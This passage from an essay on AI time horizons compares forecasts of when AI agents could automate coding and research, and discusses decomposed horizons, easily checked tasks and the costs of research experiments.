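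The estimate of a few days to a week applies to a narrower kind of work, rebuilding an existing program that comes with tests. The commenter argued that a person with a few days can make progress by starting from the next failing test, but expected a giant human team working this way to write poor code and make many mistakes wherever there were no tests. AI agents currently fail in roughly the same pattern, which is some evidence that they succeed for the same reason a human relay would. The translation of Bun into Rust fits this description well.

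One work-month, or 167 hours, appears in many forecasts. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares a one-month task to a new hire's first project, or to what a researcher who has just changed teams could do in a month. AI systems would reach this length by the end of 2027 if their time horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it has since 2024, or by the end of 2029 at the slower pace since 2019. The essay doesn't claim that a month is enough for research. It advises against extrapolating these trends much further, partly because AI systems may by then be speeding up AI research.

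Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has required a much longer horizon. The group's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that its forecasts start from METR's trend line, but such a forecast also needs a horizon at which an AI counts as an automated coder. Kokotajlo has cut his requirement from three years to one. That change alone would bring the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubled every four months, and by about 11 months if it doubled every seven.

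Why would a year be enough, when people work on some problems for ten? A comment under *METR*, the forum post that announced the time-horizon results in 2025, gives one argument. Imagine an AI that can do ten-year tasks with almost complete reliability. It would be odd if it still needed four more doublings before it could do 160-year tasks, since at some point the skills needed are the same. The commenter, who had been doing calculations with the forecaster Eli Lifland, therefore expected each doubling to take about 10% less time than the one before. If the first took four months, all later doublings, however many there were, would fit into

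4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The result depends entirely on the 10%, which nobody has measured. At 5%, the total would be 80 months. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* describes a related argument, that difficulty differs much more between short tasks than between long ones.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that this depends on why long tasks take long. Some are hard, and a sufficiently capable AI will solve them. Others just have many steps, like adding a lot of levels to a video game that already has two. An agent that occasionally makes a fatal mistake may build the second level as well as the first and still never reach the last. Tests that are easy to run help with these many-step tasks because they make mistakes less likely to be fatal.

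Steve Newman gives the longest estimate. In Second Thoughts he argues that software engineering will not be fully automated until AI systems can lead projects of 100 person-years or more. He thinks the skills that were enough for the first version of Google Docs would have been hopelessly inadequate at Scalyr, and often a hindrance. Engineers at Scalyr had to find the assumptions a multi-year plan depended on and test them early. To track down slight delays across thousands of servers, they had to choose a few points in the system to record, because recording everything would have been unmanageable. Newman doubts that practice on smaller projects teaches much of this.

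A reader who does research on language models replied that the average project in the field takes three or four months, and that even major ones seldom take more than nine. The reader added that the longer exceptions, such as GPT-4, are easy to divide, and therefore thought AI research might be easier to automate than software engineering. This is one person's experience, and it is about projects rather than research programs. A laboratory can do a dozen four-month projects in a row, choosing each one based on what it learned from the earlier ones.

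| Estimate | What it is about | What the length measures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Most tasks | One worker's stay |
| A few days to a week | Rebuilding software that has tests | One worker's stay |
| 1 month | A new hire's first project | One newcomer's work |
| 1 year, formerly 3 | An automated coder | An AI's time horizon |
| 100 person-years | Fully automated software engineering | A whole team's labor |

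Treating all of these as METR horizons would give very different dates. A 40-hour week and 100 person-years (200,000 hours) are about 12 doublings apart. That is four years if the horizon doubles every four months, and seven years if every seven months.

### Which disagreements are about definitions

Greenblatt's "month to several years" and the commenter's "few days or a week" are both right about the same AI systems doing the same tasks. The first is how long one person would need for the whole task, and the second is how long each worker must be able to work before handing it over. Suppose a new program fails 1,000 tests and a newcomer needs two hours to fix each failure. One person working alone would need 2,000 hours, so by METR's method this could count as a one-year task. METR excludes work that people could trivially split into independent pieces, but these pieces are not independent,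 because one fix can break another. Strangers could still do the job in shifts of little more than two hours, since each could run the tests to see what remains.

Greenblatt remarked that a decomposed horizon of about a week could already speed up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary 50% horizon of a week would be a much smaller achievement. An AI with a week-long decomposed horizon can do anything that a relay of workers who each spend a week can do, including some projects that last years. As an alternative, he suggested keeping the ordinary time horizon but reporting it separately for different kinds of task.

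Newman's figure of 100 person-years is also partly a matter of definition. Scalyr's engineers worked on their system for ten years, so no one spent longer than that on it, and most presumably spent less. The figure measures the size of the project an AI must be able to lead, not how long any one instance would have to keep working. Newman also has a more ambitious target than Greenblatt, which is to automate the whole profession rather than just speed it up.

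Some disagreements remain even with all this set aside. Newman thinks large projects need skills that smaller ones don't teach, while the commenter who imagined 160-year tasks thinks the same skills work at every size. Agents that master one-year projects would test these views. If they then handled ten-year projects with little further training, that would be strong evidence against Newman's view. The commenter's view would be in doubt if they failed in new ways, for example by never revising a plan whose assumptions had proved false.

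How fast the overhead of restarting grows and whether an instance can pick up judgment from records are also questions of fact. The commenter under Greenblatt's post reasoned from the decomposed view that if current agents do well mainly because their tasks are easy to hand to a giant team of people who know little about the project, they should do noticeably worse on tasks where such a team would fail. They should also be weak at learning on the job, and people should stay closely involved for longer. Greenblatt was uncertain how much a team can accomplish when it must divide a task heavily but can use far more labor, and no experiment has measured this for research.

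Under any definition, a decomposed horizon worked out in hindsight, from Krebs's notebook for example, will often be too short. A task may be easy to pass from person to person once somebody knows which information matters, but the people doing it may not know that. The horizon will be shorter still if outsiders divide up the project beforehand, as the experimenters did for the microtask programmers.

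### Long scores on tasks that are easy to check

The time horizon of a single AI system varies widely with the task. Greenblatt estimated that horizons on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas were around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and possibly more than 100 times. He thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Since Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours on that suite, these estimates imply around 240 hours (six working weeks) on the first kind of task and four to six hours on the second. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI must use a computer by looking at the screen.

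Even a horizon of several years on easily checked software tasks would not show that an AI could redirect a research program, because the aim of these tasks is fixed at the start. Before Greenblatt's agents began their largest projects, he spent only an hour or two writing down what they should pursue, which metrics they should use and what tools they would have. The agents then completed months of work, but nothing they found could have shown that the aim was wrong. For example, an agent told to reproduce an existing program can discover that its own code is bad, but not that it should have been writing a different program.

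METR's own tasks have a milder form of the same limit. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* criticizes the suite for containing only precisely specified tasks that a computer can score, none of which require a new idea. Epoch AI makes a similar point about research at AI companies, where someone may have to coordinate five projects and work with a million lines of code without knowing exactly what would count as success. An agent's score on METR's tasks could improve for years without anyone learning how well it would do that kind of research.

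A test of redirection would need a project that starts with a plausible but mistaken aim. The evidence against the aim would have to arrive gradually, in results that each look nearly normal, and the score would depend on when the agent changed course. The test would also need projects with the right aim, because otherwise an agent that abandoned every project at the first odd result would score very well. The NeurIPS questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave to agents come closest to such a test. Those agents never fundamentally changed direction, even after reviewers had told them what was wrong, so their failure is little evidence of how long an instance must be able to keep working on a project.

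### Useful work from short episodes

A short horizon is no proof that an AI is useless for long research either. Suppose each day-long episode has only a 1% chance of producing a worthwhile result. The chance that 500 separate attempts produce at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Looking for security holes in software is a bit like this, because different workers can look in different places and others can follow up the most promising leads. No worker has to know what all the others did.

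Someone still has to recognize the good results. Suppose a quick check passes every good result and 5% of the bad ones. The 500 attempts would then leave about five good results and 25 bad ones, and an expert could sort through those 30. Without the check, the expert would have to read all 500 and might do better to work on the problem directly.

Short episodes can also speed up research that people direct. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected that by early 2027 AI systems would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a company's own research engineer a full day, if the engineer knows little about the specific task. He thought such systems might roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies. His agents had already done straightforward pieces of safety research that he estimated would take a person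 a day to a few weeks. They were bad at judging what was worth doing, and he often compensated by having them do much more work.

Earlier systems with short horizons had less effect than their scores might suggest. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* offers reasons why so many tasks that take people an hour or even ten minutes still had no automated replacement, including that horizons differ a lot between fields and that tasks in real jobs are hard to separate from one another. Explaining a single ten-minute task to an AI may take a person longer than doing it, so the person loses the time that restarting requires. METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. Even if an AI needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

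The cost of experiments is a further limit, because cheap labor doesn't reduce it. If each of those 500 attempts needs a $10 experiment, the experiments cost $5,000. At $10,000 each, they cost $5 million, and a researcher who can tell in advance which 20 are worth running saves $4.8 million. Greenblatt notes that machine learning research usually requires either expensive experiments or good judgment about ideas and results. He expects it to be at least several years before AI systems use such resources as efficiently as the best human experts.
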